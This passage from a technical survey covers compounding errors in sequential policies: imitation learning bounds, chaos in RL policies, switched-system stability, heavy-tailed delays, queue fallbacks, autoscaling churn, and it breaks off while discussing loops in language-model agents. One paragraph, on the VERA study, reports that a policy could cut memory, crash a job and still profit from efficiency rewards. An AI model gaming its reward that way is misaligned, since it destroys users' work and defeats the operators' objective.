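To see why, suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, that the expert pays nothing, and that the copy never recovers from its first mistake. The first mistake comes at any given step with a probability of about ε, and every step from then on may cost 1. Over T steps, the expected cost is at most about

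ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2,

which is of order εT². With ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, εT² is 100. If each mistake cost 1 and had no later effect, the expected cost would be εT, or 0.1.

An exact calculation for the copy that never recovers gives an expected loss of about 48, but few runs have a loss close to that. About 90 percent of runs contain no mistake and have no loss. The rest have losses between 1 and 1,000, averaging about 500. If the copy instead recovered after ten steps on average, each mistake would add a loss of about 10, and the expected loss would be about 1. Learning to recover would therefore reduce the expected loss as much as making mistakes about fifty times rarer. Ross and Bagnell proposed two training methods in which the copy acts for itself over several episodes, so it can also learn about states it reaches through its own mistakes.

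### When longer runs make imitation harder

The quadratic bound keeps ε fixed as T grows. But longer demonstrations also contain more data, so a copy trained on them may make fewer mistakes per step. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster and colleagues measured error over whole runs instead of single steps. They showed that longer runs may not make imitation harder when the copy is trained with the log-loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability.

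A simplified version of the argument uses a deterministic expert and a list of K candidate policies that includes the expert's. The learner picks any candidate that matches all n demonstrations. A candidate that departs from the expert in a fraction δ of runs passes this test with probability (1 − δ)^n. With 95 percent confidence, every candidate that passes therefore has

δ ≤ ln(20K) / n.

With a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, δ is at most 1.7 percent for runs of any length T. If the loss in a run can't exceed B, the expected extra loss is at most δB. This bound grows in proportion to T if B does, as when each step can add up to 1 to the loss, but not with the square of T.

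The argument requires the copy to match the expert's actions exactly, which is possible when the actions are words or chess moves. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that the argument fails for continuous quantities such as joint torques. A policy can learn such a quantity from n exact examples with an error of about 1/n and still almost never output exactly the right value. The policy then departs from the expert in every run by the whole-run measure, so δ is 1 and the bound is not useful.

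Simchowitz and colleagues then proved that small errors can grow exponentially in this setting. Their systems are stable in a strong sense, because the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody acts. The learner does not know how the system responds to actions and cannot experiment with it. Its policy must be smooth and have no memory, and any random noise in its actions must not depend on the state. For every method that produces such policies, there is some system and expert for which the expected extra cost is at least

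c × min(1.05^T × ε_n, 1/(ML²)).

Here ε_n is the error a good method can achieve in the expert's own states with n demonstrations, L limits the slope of the policy's output, M limits how sharply that slope changes, and c is a constant. Over 200 steps, 1.05^T is about 17,000. The cap is higher for smoother policies, so smoothing an imitating policy does not avoid this bound.

A one-dimensional example shows how a copy of an expert can destabilise a stable system. Let x be the deviation from the expert's path and u the action. The next deviation is 0.5x + u in the first system and 0.5x − u in the second, so with no action it halves at every step in both. The first system's expert uses u = −0.6x and the second's uses u = 0.6x, and each cuts the deviation to a tenth of its size at every step. But if a copy of the first expert controls the second system, the next deviation is 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x,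 and an error of 0.0001 grows past 1 in 97 steps.

If the demonstrations never deviate from the path, they do not reveal which system the copy is in. In this example, the copy could stay safe by not responding to deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues use two-dimensional systems in their proof, where doing so is impossible because matching the demonstrations destabilises one system or the other.

Removing any one of the restrictions on the policy defeats the construction. Suppose the copy in the example commits to a chunk of four actions, the ones the first expert would take in the first system. In the second system, the deviation goes from x to 1.1x, 0.49x, 0.25x and 0.12x. The copy's first action is still wrong, but the copy does not react to the result, and the system's own stability shrinks the error. In a simulation of a difficult stable system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary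 behaviour cloning accumulated large errors. A diffusion policy, which can represent complicated action probabilities, did better, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. The errors from doing nothing or acting at random did not accumulate, so both eventually did better than all the learned policies.

The table compares the conditions behind these results.

| Setting | Extra cost over T steps | Main conditions |
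|---|---|---|
| Fixed error rate ε per step | At most of order εT² | No step costs more than 1 |
| Departure from the expert in a fraction δ of runs | At most δB | The copy can match actions exactly, and no run costs more than B |
| Continuous actions, narrow demonstrations | At least of order 1.05^T × ε_n, up to a cap | Worst-case unknown system, smooth policy without memory |
| Continuous actions, widely spread demonstrations | Limited compounding | Smooth expert that keeps the system stable |

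The last row also comes from Simchowitz and colleagues. Even plain behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth if the demonstrations cover enough of the states around the expert's usual path. If the system is unstable without control and the demonstrations are narrow, no policy learned from them alone can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

The exponential bound concerns worst-case systems built for the proof, so it does not predict how fast errors grow on a particular robot. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the large error occurs in these systems with at least a fixed probability, so it would appear in ordinary tests and is not a rare failure.

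### Measuring how fast small differences grow

The *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast nearby runs of a system separate or converge. Start two runs in almost the same state, and let d_t be the distance between them after t steps. The largest exponent is

λ = the limit of (1/t) × ln(d_t / d_0),

with d_0 taken toward zero and then t toward infinity. The distance therefore changes roughly as e^(λt) while it remains small. For the copy above, whose deviation grows by 10 percent per step, λ = ln 1.1, or about 0.095.

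A state with N numbers has N exponents, one for each independent direction. If the largest exponent is negative, nearby runs converge. If it is positive but the sum of all N is negative, runs separate in some directions while the volume they occupy shrinks. Such a system is *chaotic*, meaning its runs stay within a limited region, but a tiny difference at the start makes their later states unpredictable.

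Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for policies trained with SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on runs simulated with that model. Young and Pugeault trained each algorithm three times on each of seven simulated tasks: moving a point to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a half-cheetah run. They perturbed the state and kept the policy's parameters fixed, whereas Rahn and colleagues had perturbed the parameters.

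For each starting state, they created one copy per state variable, each 0.0001 away from the original. They ran the system for 1,000 steps and recorded how much each copy's difference from the original grew or shrank. Every ten steps, they reset the size of the differences and made them perpendicular again, because otherwise the differences would stop being small and would all turn toward the direction of fastest growth. They calculated the exponents from the average logarithmic growth per step, then averaged them over 20 starting states.

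In the point and pole tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative largest exponents, so their policies corrected small disturbances, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. All three algorithms were chaotic in the four walking, standing and running tasks. In one example, changing the walker's starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different runs after about 50 steps. For a SAC walker, some small changes to the starting state greatly reduced the total reward, although the policy did well on average.

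Young and Pugeault also tested a controller that takes no action, which had an exponent of zero in every task. They concluded that the trained policies affect the system's stability. But a walker that takes no action probably falls and lies still, so the comparison does not show that a policy could walk without amplifying small differences.

To reduce the exponents, they added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training objective. The algorithm imagines three runs from the same state, and the penalty is the variance among them, summed over the imagined steps. A policy therefore scores better when its imagined runs stay close together. The table shows the effect, with total rewards out of a possible 1,000.

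| Task | Largest exponent, ordinary | Largest exponent, with penalty | Reward, ordinary | Reward, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Pole balancing | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker running | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
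| Half-cheetah running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

The exponent fell in six tasks but became negative in only one. For the standing walker, a difference of 0.0001 would take about 55 steps to grow to 1 without the penalty and about 140 with it. For the walking walker, the time would rise only from 57 to 66 steps. When the team added random noise to every observation, the penalty improved the average reward in four of six tasks and left it about the same in the other two.

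A large exponent does not necessarily mean large losses. The ordinary standing walker had the largest exponent in the table and still earned 973 points. Two runs can drift far apart while both keep the walker upright. These experiments support the claim that trained policies can amplify tiny errors exponentially, but the exponents do not measure how often the amplified error causes a fall.

### Switching between two stable modes

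Exponential growth can also come from the switching itself. In control engineering, a *switched system* moves between several modes, each with its own rule of motion. Lin and Antsaklis (2009), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, note that such a system can diverge even if every mode is stable on its own, and that careful switching can stabilise one whose modes are all unstable.

The following example is similar to one by Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*. Two numbers, x1 and x2, describe how far a system is from its target, which is at zero. They change at these rates:

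mode A1: dx1/dt = −0.1x1 + x2 and dx2/dt = −10x1 − 0.1x2

mode A2: dx1/dt = −0.1x1 + 10x2 and dx2/dt = −x1 − 0.1x2

In matrix form, A1 = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]] and A2 = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]]. In either mode, the state circles the target clockwise along a shrinking ellipse, taking about 2 units of time per turn and ending each turn 18 percent closer. The ellipses of A1 are about 3.2 times as high as they are wide, and those of A2 are wider than they are high by the same ratio.

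Suppose a policy uses A2 when x1 and x2 have the same sign (quadrants 1 and 3) and A1 when their signs differ (quadrants 2 and 4). Starting at (0, 1), mode A2 carries the state along a quarter of a wide ellipse to (3.01, 0). Without shrinkage, it would reach (√10, 0). Mode A1 then carries it along a quarter of a tall ellipse to (0, −9.05). The state's distance from the origin grows about threefold every quarter turn, or 82-fold per full turn. Lecture slides from TU Delft use the same matrices with every entry ten times as large, which gives the same paths at ten times the speed.

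The next table compares this rule with others, all over the time of one full turn.

| Switching rule | Switches | Distance from the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in either mode | 0 | 18 percent smaller |
| A2 in quadrants 1 and 3, A1 in 2 and 4 | 4 | 82 times as large |
| A1 in quadrants 1 and 3, A2 in 2 and 4 | 4 | 122 times smaller |
| Alternate extremely fast, with equal time in each mode | Very many | 18 percent smaller |

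The second and third rules switch at the same rate, but one causes a disaster and the other brings the system to its target faster than either mode alone. The danger depends on when the policy switches, just as a push can raise or stop a swing depending on its timing. A sign error in the policy's x1 input would therefore turn the better rule into the worse one. Very fast switching is harmless here because the system then follows the average of the two modes, which is stable.

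### How long a policy should wait between switches

Requiring a minimum time between switches, the *dwell time*, can rule out this kind of growth. Lin and Antsaklis explain that if every mode is exponentially stable, a long enough dwell time guarantees that the switched system is stable too. In the example, staying in one mode for a time τ multiplies the distance by at most √10 × e^(−0.1τ). This factor is below 1 if τ is more than 11.5 units, or nearly six turns. The limit is almost exact, since switching every 11.4 units can still make the distance grow by about 1 percent per switch.

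A policy may occasionally need to switch sooner. The *average dwell time* allows this by limiting the number of switches N(t) up to time t:

N(t) ≤ N_0 + t/τ_a.

Here τ_a is the average dwell time and N_0, the *chatter bound*, is the number of extra switches allowed in a quick burst. With N_0 = 3 and τ_a = 12, the example is stable in the long run, but three badly timed switches at the start can still multiply the distance by 82 before it begins to fall. A system proven stable in the long run can therefore still have a large temporary loss, which a bridge or a patient may not survive.

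Waiting also delays the response when conditions change, and the guarantee requires every mode to be stable on its own. That assumption is reasonable when a policy chooses between two complete controllers but usually false when it chooses between raw actions, because a car that keeps accelerating or a service that keeps removing servers will not settle down. Lin and Antsaklis warn that staying too long in an unstable mode or switching to it too often can cause instability.

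*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) gives a different condition, which sets no waiting time. Each mode has its own energy function, which is zero at the target and never rises while that mode is active. The system is stable if, each time it re-enters a mode, that mode's energy is lower than when the system last left it. A suitable energy for A2 is x1² + 10x2². Under the harmful rule, this energy is 9 when the system leaves A2 and about 820 when it returns. Under the helpful rule, it is lower at every return than when the system last left A2.

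For some conventional controllers, engineers can prove that such conditions hold. In *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, Branicky (1995) proved that a type of aircraft control system that switches between two controllers is stable for a realistic set of cases. Engineers had previously checked its stability only by extensive simulation. Such a proof needs equations for each mode and for the switching rule. These equations are harder to obtain when the switching rule is a neural network and the environment is known only through data.

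Testing many switching patterns cannot fully replace a proof of stability, because even a test of every repeating pattern can miss a problem. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (Morris, 2025) constructs a system with four state variables and four modes that converges to its target under every periodic switching pattern but is not uniformly stable under arbitrary switching.

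### From exponential growth to a power law

Exponential growth by itself does not produce a heavy tail, but it does if the growth lasts for a random time. Suppose a deviation starts with a loss of 1, the loss grows as L = e^(λt), and the system recovers at a constant rate μ. The probability that it has not recovered by time t is e^(−μt). The loss exceeds x only if recovery takes longer than ln(x)/λ, so

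P(L > x) = e^(−μ ln(x)/λ) = x^(−μ/λ).

This is a power law with tail index α = μ/λ. With λ = 0.10 and μ = 0.15 per step, α is 1.5. Recovery takes 6.7 steps on average, and the median loss is 1.6. But a loss above 1,000 requires 69 steps without recovery, and about 3 deviations in 100,000 last that long. As in the earlier example with this tail index, the mean is 3 and the variance is infinite. If average recovery time rises to ten steps, α falls to 1 and the mean becomes infinite too.

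A time limit cuts off the tail, because if every episode ends H steps after the deviation begins, no loss can exceed e^(λH). With H = 20, the maximum loss is 7.4 and 5 percent of deviations reach it, so these look like a cluster of equally bad runs. With H = 50 the maximum is 148, and with H = 100 it is about 22,000. Going from 50 to 100 steps raises the mean loss only from 2.84 to 2.99, but the standard deviation rises from 6 to 24. A company that tests with short episodes and then runs the policy without a limit could therefore measure the mean quite accurately but greatly underestimate the tail.

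The power law depends on the loss growing exponentially. If the loss grows linearly with time, as when every step after a mistake adds 1 to it, the same random recovery gives an exponential tail. If the loss grows with the square of time, P(L > x) falls as e^(−μ√x), up to a constant factor in the exponent. This tail is heavy in the strict sense but falls faster than any power law.

The recovery rate may also change as the loss grows. In the example, one deviation in 1,000 reaches a loss of 100. If an operator notices this and raises the recovery rate to 0.5 per step, the tail index beyond 100 becomes 5, and only one deviation in 100 million leads to a loss above 1,000. If the policy instead enters unfamiliar states where it recovers at a rate of 0.05, the index falls to 0.5 and the mean loss is infinite. A test with a few hundred deviations would probably include no losses above 100, so it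 could not distinguish these cases.

Young and Pugeault provide some evidence for exponential growth in trained policies, but only in simulation, and they measured the distance between states rather than the loss. The growth also has to stop once two runs are as far apart as the task allows. If the loss were proportional to the distance and the distance grew from 0.0001 to 1, a power law could hold over at most a factor of 10,000 in loss.

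They did not measure a recovery rate. Chaotic runs do not converge again once they separate, so recovery would need a separate definition, such as the walker regaining its balance after a stumble. A tester could then record how long each stumble lasts. If the recovery rate is constant, the logarithm of the share of stumbles still unresolved falls linearly over time, and the slope gives μ. The growth rate of the loss during stumbles gives λ. If both rates stay constant, the ratio μ/λ should match a tail index fitted directly to the losses.

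### Starting over after every interruption

Thrashing can also produce a heavy tail if each reversal discards unfinished work. Suppose the five-minute start-up in the earlier server example has a 0.2 probability each minute of being cancelled and restarted by the policy. The expected time until a start-up succeeds is (0.8^(−5) − 1)/0.2, or about 10 minutes. Under the same policy, copying a database that needs 30 uninterrupted minutes would take 2.8 days on average. The expected delay grows exponentially with the length of the task.

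*Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2007) derives the tail of the total completion time for computer jobs that lose all progress when a processor fails. If failures arrive at a constant rate b, a job that needs t minutes without interruption takes (e^(bt) − 1)/b minutes on average. If the probability that a job is longer than t is e^(−at), the total time has a power-law tail with index a/b. The mathematics resembles the growth-and-recovery case, with job length in place of the time to recovery.

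For example, suppose jobs need an hour on average and failures come every 100 minutes on average. Then a/b is 5/3, and the mean total time is 150 minutes. A job that needs 500 minutes takes about ten days on average. Roughly one job in 2,600 takes more than ten days, by the formula of Asmussen and colleagues. Without failures, practically no job would take that long.

Asmussen and colleagues prove that the total time is heavy-tailed whenever job lengths have no upper limit, whatever the distribution of failures. If job lengths and times between failures have the same distribution, the tail index is 1, even when that distribution is light-tailed. If all jobs have the same length, the tail is exponential. The five-minute start-up has a fixed length, so its delays can be long but are not heavy-tailed. A maximum job length also eventually cuts off the power law.

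Saving progress removes most of the delay. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, the 500-minute job would take about 526 minutes on average instead of ten days, ignoring the time to save. *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing* (2018) shows that whether the expected completion time is infinite depends on how the tail of the time to failure compares with the tail of the task length, or of the first segment's length if there are checkpoints. A comparable remedy for a policy that thrashes is to let it finish each start-up.

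These results assume that interruptions arrive independently of the job's progress, and Asmussen and colleagues did not test them on learned policies. A policy's reversals may depend on how much of the work is done. Delays will be longer than the formula predicts if the policy tends to cancel long tasks just before they finish, and shorter if it rarely cancels a task that is well under way.

Operators also use restarts on purpose, to rescue a run that is stuck. According to *Tail-behavior roadmap for sharp restart* (2020), restarting on a fixed timer can lower the mean completion time while making extreme times much more likely, or do the reverse. Suppose an attempt takes 1 minute half the time and 10 minutes otherwise, for a mean of 5.5 minutes. If the operator restarts every attempt that has not finished after 1 minute, the mean falls to 2 minutes. But about one run in 1,000 now takes more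 than 10 minutes, which was impossible without restarts.

Restarting a process on a fixed timer can turn a power-law tail into an exponential one, as long as each attempt is a fresh draw with the same chance of success. If some tasks are harder than others, a restart repeats the same difficulty, as with the jobs that Asmussen and colleagues studied. An operator can check which case applies by restarting a sample of stuck runs and comparing their success rate with that of first attempts.

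## Queues and computing clusters: backlog, scaling reversals and fallback rules

In a queue, a wrong action in a rare state can lead to unbounded loss, because the backlog can grow without limit. A good policy seldom lets the backlog get long, but a wrong choice when it is long makes it longer still. Walton and Xu (2021) note in *Learning and Information in Stochastic Networks and Queues* that queues often violate two common assumptions of reinforcement learning theory, that the number of states is finite and that rewards are bounded.

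### A fault that training seldom reaches

Suppose that, under a good policy, the backlog rises by one request with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise falls by one, unless it is already empty. In the long run, the chance that n or more requests are waiting is (2/3)^n. The average backlog is 2, and it exceeds 30 in about 3.5 steps per million. Because this chance falls exponentially as n grows, the backlog is not heavy-tailed.

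Suppose a learned policy acts equally well up to a backlog of 30 but chooses wrongly above it, which swaps the two probabilities. Each time the backlog reaches 31, it has a one-in-three chance of never returning to 30. Starting from an empty queue, the backlog takes about 4.3 million steps on average to reach 31, so a training run of a million steps has a 79 percent chance of never encountering the fault.

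In deployment, the backlog starts to grow without recovering after about 7 million steps on average. At one decision per second, that is about 12 weeks, and the backlog then grows by roughly 17,000 requests a day. The total waiting time grows with the square of the time since this growth began. If operators notice and intervene at a constant rate, the reasoning of the previous section implies that the tail of the total waiting time is heavy in the strict sense but lighter than any power law.

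### A trusted rule outside a boundary

Wigmore, Shrader and Modiano (2024) call this cycle the *extrapolation loop* in *Intervention-Assisted Policy Gradient Methods for Online Stochastic Queuing Network Optimization*. They study communication networks, where packets of data wait in queues for a link. A simulator usually interrupts the loop by resetting the queues from time to time, but they wanted a policy to learn on a live network, where a reset may be very disruptive or impossible.

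In their method, the learned policy acts while the total backlog is at or below a threshold, and a trusted rule acts whenever it is above. In networks where only one link can transmit at a time, the trusted rule is MaxWeight, which multiplies each queue's backlog by the current capacity of its link and activates the link with the largest product. MaxWeight does not require the arrival rates, and Walton and Xu explain that it stabilises a network whenever any policy can. It may still cause long delays, so a learned policy could improve on it.

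The proof of stability uses an energy function Φ, which grows with the backlog. The trusted rule must satisfy

expected change in Φ over one step ≤ −(1 + q) + B × 1[s is in S₁],

where q is the total backlog, S₁ is a bounded set of states, B is a constant, and the last factor is 1 inside S₁ and 0 outside. Outside S₁, the energy therefore falls on average, and it falls faster when the backlog is longer. In the example above, one can use Φ = 5q². Under the good policy, its expected change is 5 − 2q, which meets the condition for every backlog of 6 or more, so S₁ contains the backlogs from 0 to 5.

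Below the threshold, the learned policy may raise the energy, but only by a limited amount, because that region is bounded and only finitely many packets can arrive in one step. Above the threshold, the trusted rule keeps bringing the energy down. Whatever actions the neural network outputs, the combined policy therefore satisfies the same condition with a larger B and a larger bounded set, and its long-run average backlog is finite.

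A backlog can be finite and still be long. If the learned policy in the example chose wrongly at every backlog up to a threshold of 30, and a good rule took over above that, the backlog would hover around 30 instead of averaging 2. The threshold therefore largely determines how much harm a bad learned policy can do.

To choose the threshold, Wigmore and colleagues ran the trusted rule alone and measured the average change in energy at each backlog. They then looked for the backlog above which energy reliably fell. Long backlogs were rare in this run too, so their averages were noisy. In a network with four users, the threshold was 44 using raw averages and 22 using smoothed ones.

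The threshold can rise as the policy improves, but only after runs in which the trusted rule took over often enough. Without this condition, the threshold could keep rising while the policy never visited the states near it. Raising the threshold too quickly is also risky, because the backlog may grow with it before the policy has learned to control the backlog.

### What the comparison with unassisted learning supports

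Wigmore and colleagues tested the method in four simulated networks, running each algorithm five times per network without resetting the queues. They compared it with two algorithms that learn without a trusted rule. One was a version of PPO for average costs, and the other used rewards designed to teach stability first.

In three of the networks, neither unassisted algorithm stopped the backlog from growing. In the smallest network, the PPO version succeeded in all five runs and the other algorithm in three. Learning with the trusted rule led to a lower average backlog than the classical rules in all four networks. The better of the two assisted algorithms took about 100,000 steps to overtake the classical rule in two of the networks and about 300,000 in the other two.

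The smallest network was also the only one that random actions could stabilise. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so the failures in the other networks may come largely from the policy's early actions. These failures show that unassisted learning on a live queue can fail badly, but not how often a well-trained policy would enter the loop from a rare backlog. The published results are averages, so they do not show how the trusted rule changes the tail of the backlog distribution.

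The earlier *RL-QN* (Liu, Xie and Modiano, 2020) also hands control to a trusted rule outside a bounded region. Inside the region, it estimates how the network responds to each action and calculates the best policy for an imaginary network in which no queue can hold more than U packets. In some episodes it takes random actions there to collect data, and these episodes become rarer over time.

Liu and colleagues prove that, once the method has learned this policy, the chance of leaving the region falls exponentially as U grows. The backlog that builds up during each excursion grows only as a power of U, so a large enough U brings the average backlog as close to the optimum as desired. In the example, raising U from 20 to 30 makes excursions about 58 times rarer.

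A larger region takes more data to learn. With four queues, there are about 194,000 combinations of backlogs for U = 20 and 2.8 million for U = 40, and the policy seldom visits most of the additional ones. The proof also assumes that the best policy for the imaginary network reduces long backlogs. Wigmore and colleagues do not need this assumption about the learned policy, but they guarantee only that the backlog stays finite, not that it is close to optimal.

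Both methods trigger the fallback with a quantity that the operator can measure directly, whereas other methods use the policy's own uncertainty. Both also allow control to switch back and forth between the policy and the fallback at the boundary. This does little harm if changing a transmission decision has no penalty. In a computing cluster, however, reversing a scaling decision may discard a server that has just finished starting.

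### How automatic scaling starts to cycle

Many companies add and remove servers with a simple rule based on average load. Qu, Calheiros and Buyya (2016), in *Auto-scaling Web Applications in Clouds*, show how such a rule can reverse itself even when traffic is steady. Suppose the rule adds a server when load exceeds 70 percent and removes one when load is below 50 percent. If one server is running at 71 percent, the rule adds another. The load on each falls to about 35 percent, so the rule removes one, the load on the remaining server returns to 71 percent, and the cycle repeats.

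The thresholds are too close together for such a small cluster. If n servers are just above an upper limit H, adding one reduces the load on each to about

H × n / (n + 1).

To prevent the cycle, the removal limit has to be below the load per server just after a server is added. With H = 70 percent, the load falls to 35 percent in a cluster that started with one server, 47 percent with two and 52.5 percent with three. A removal limit of 50 percent therefore causes cycling in clusters that start with one or two servers, but not with three or more. A limit of 30 percent would prevent it at every size, but larger clusters would then keep idle servers for longer. Qu and colleagues describe a method that avoids this by raising the removal limit as the cluster grows.

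Start-up delay can cause reversals even if the thresholds are far enough apart. Suppose two servers run at 80 percent load. If servers started instantly, the rule would add one, load would fall to 53 percent, and the rule would stop there. If a server takes five minutes to start and the rule checks only the running servers once a minute, it orders five servers before the first is ready. The other four then start one by one, and each time load falls to 40 percent and the rule removes a server, so four of the five start-ups are wasted.

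A *cooldown period*, during which the rule takes no further action, prevents this. According to Qu and colleagues, it should last at least as long as a server takes to start. With a five-minute cooldown, the rule orders one server, and by the time it can act again, that server is running and no more are needed. A cooldown is a practical version of the dwell time in the previous section.

A cooldown slows the response to a surge. If traffic suddenly requires six more servers, a rule that orders one every five minutes takes 30 minutes to have them all running, compared with 10 minutes for a rule that orders one every minute. A cooldown also does not correct badly chosen thresholds, so in the 71 percent case it only slows the cycle.

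### Learned scaling in a cluster

*Learning to Remember* (Shaikh, Reali and Femminella, 2026) tested learned scaling on two laboratory clusters running Kubernetes, a widely used system for running copies of a program, called replicas, across many machines. The tests replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure Functions service for 1,000 one-minute steps. The learned policy chose a target for processor use, and Kubernetes' own autoscaler added or removed replicas to meet it. The policy could also double or triple the recorded traffic.

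The main version used a two-layer neural network that weighted the last eight minutes of observations by importance. Shaikh and colleagues compared it with a simpler one-layer network, the Kubernetes autoscaler at a fixed 50 percent target, and KEDA, a common tool that in this study set the number of replicas from the request rate. The 95th-percentile latency is the response time that 5 percent of requests exceed. Churn is the total number of replicas added or removed, so a change from 10 replicas to 15 counts as five.

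| Controller | Average replicas | Churn | 95th-percentile latency | 99th-percentile latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer policy | 11.7 | 929 | 38 ms | 59 ms |
| One-layer policy | 1.3 | 52 | 114 ms | 175 ms |
| KEDA | 47–48 | 2,230–2,325 | 31–34 ms | 35–38 ms |
| Two-layer policy, traffic as recorded | 8.9 | 611 | 50 ms | 80 ms |
| Kubernetes autoscaler, traffic as recorded | 1.5 | 97 | not given | 180 ms |

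The first two rows are averages over ten runs. KEDA had one run on each cluster, and the last two rows are single runs on the second cluster.

The two-layer policy had 18 times the churn of the one-layer policy but a third of its 99th-percentile latency. The one-layer policy had low churn because it failed to respond to traffic surges, keeping two or fewer replicas 96 percent of the time. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that churn alone is not a reliable sign of instability, since frequent scaling can be deliberate and useful.

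Good latency also does not show that every scaling change was necessary. Ten surges that each take a cluster from 1 to 48 replicas and back produce a churn of 940. Under steady traffic, alternating between 11 and 12 replicas every minute produces about the same churn with no benefit. Telling these cases apart requires the test from the first section, which compares results on the same traffic with fewer reversals.

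The two-layer policy rarely switched targets and chose 30 percent in most steps. The Kubernetes autoscaler produced the changes in replicas, so measuring only the policy's actions would miss most of the scaling activity. A fixed 30 percent target might have done nearly as well, but the baselines did not include one.

The comparison with KEDA is less certain than the one between the two learned policies. Shaikh and colleagues report 59 percent less churn than KEDA, but they compare an average over five traffic selections with KEDA's results on one. The mean test load varied almost fivefold between selections.

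The latency percentiles also don't show how slow requests cluster in time. KEDA had the lowest 99th-percentile latency, but it had up to 24 consecutive minutes in which at least a tenth of requests took more than 50 milliseconds. The longest such stretch for the two-layer policy was 5 minutes. Someone using the service during such a stretch may care more about its length than about the percentile for the whole test.

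### Counting actions, and scaling memory instead of servers

Kumar, Verma and Buyya (2026), in *Stability-Aware Proactive Autoscaling Using a Double Deep Q-Network in Cloud Computing Environments*, trained a policy to add a replica, remove one or hold. They tested it in a simulated cluster of seven machines, with a workload built from 5,000 job records. The baselines included several other learned methods and a threshold rule with limits of 70 and 40 percent. Their method made 2,488 scaling changes and caused 1,246 restarts, which they report as fewer than the alternatives. Of all requests, 11.81 percent took longer than the four-second limit. Their evaluation did not include a latency percentile.

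The method estimates the number of replicas needed and moves only 60 percent of the way there. If the estimate alternated between 10 and 20 every minute, the actual number would swing between about 13 and 17. This would reduce churn by more than half but leave the number of scaling changes the same, since each change counts once whatever its size. The 2,488 changes are therefore not comparable with the churn figures from Shaikh and colleagues.

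Kumar and colleagues also define a stability score,

1 / (1 + αF + βR),

where F is the number of scaling changes, R is the number of restarts, and α and β are weights. A controller that never changed anything and caused no restarts would get the highest possible score, even if most requests were late. The one-layer policy from the previous study shows why such a score needs to be read together with latency.

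Learned policies can also adjust a running program's memory limit. Pramono, Ren and Peng (2026), in *VERA*, trained one to change a container's limit by up to 10 percent every two seconds. A limit that is too low kills the program, and a long scientific job may lose all its work. On a live Google cluster, the policy recovered 31.6 percent of the unused memory and caused at most one such failure in 100 runs. The default Kubernetes tool's recommendation would have been too low in 30 runs. By the method described earlier, one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5 percent.

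Pramono and colleagues also found that they had to end a training episode when the program ran out of memory. Otherwise, a policy could cut memory aggressively, incur the penalty for one crash and then earn enough efficiency rewards to outweigh it, so the average reward would favour a policy that destroys a job.

### Overload that continues after its cause has gone

A service may stay overloaded after a surge has passed. Suppose it can process 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 700. A short surge leaves 10,000 requests waiting, which is ten seconds of work. Users' programs resend a request up to twice, each time they wait five seconds without an answer. The service works through the queue in order, so it spends its time on requests the senders have already abandoned.

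Every new request now fails and is sent three times, which brings the load to 2,100 per second. The queue keeps growing although the original demand is back to 700. The machines are fully busy but do almost no useful work, as in memory thrashing. Engineers call this a *metastable failure*. The operator can shrink the queue only by reducing the original demand below 333 requests per second, by more than doubling the capacity, or by discarding abandoned requests.

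A learned policy could make such a failure worse. When a service is overloaded, its processor use stays at 100 percent whether it needs one more server or twice as many as it has, so a policy that relies on this measure may add servers far too slowly.

The scaling studies above do not document a production outage of this kind, with or without a learned policy. Shaikh and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues took demand from recorded workloads, so failed requests created no further traffic and a retry loop could not form. Testing for such a loop requires simulated users who resend failed requests.

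The most direct safeguard is a limit on retries, which works independently of the scaling policy. If the service limits retries to 10 percent of original requests, the load in the example cannot exceed 770 requests per second at normal demand. That is below the capacity of 1,000, so the queue shrinks once the surge ends, even if the policy adds no servers.

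## Language-model agents: loops and differences between runs

A *language-model agent* is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer and adds the result to the text that the model reads at the next step. The answer is often a *tool call*, such as a web search, an edit to a file or a click on a button. Such an agent is a sequential policy. At step t it receives the *context*

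h_t = (instruction, o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t),

where each o is an observation and each a an earlier action, and it draws its next action from a distribution π(a | h_t).

The agent's own past actions are therefore part of its input. This should help it avoid loops. A deterministic policy without memory repeats itself forever once a state recurs, but a growing context never recurs exactly, and the agent can read in it that a click failed and try something else. However, language models learn to continue patterns in text, so a record of five failed clicks in a row may make the same click more likely. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) point to another cause of loops. A failed action often leaves the environment unchanged, so the model sees the same observation again and gets no new information that would suggest an alternative.

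Many agents drop the oldest steps when the context gets too long. If a loop lasts until only repeated steps remain in the context, the context is almost the same in every round. Only a random draw or a change in the environment can then end the loop.

### Four kinds of loop

The switch rate is a poor measure of whether an agent is stuck, because it is zero for an agent stuck repeating one action and 100 percent for one stuck alternating between two.

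| Kind of loop | Example | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Clicking the same dead button ten times | 0 |
| Alternation | Opening a folder, going back, opening it again | 100 percent |
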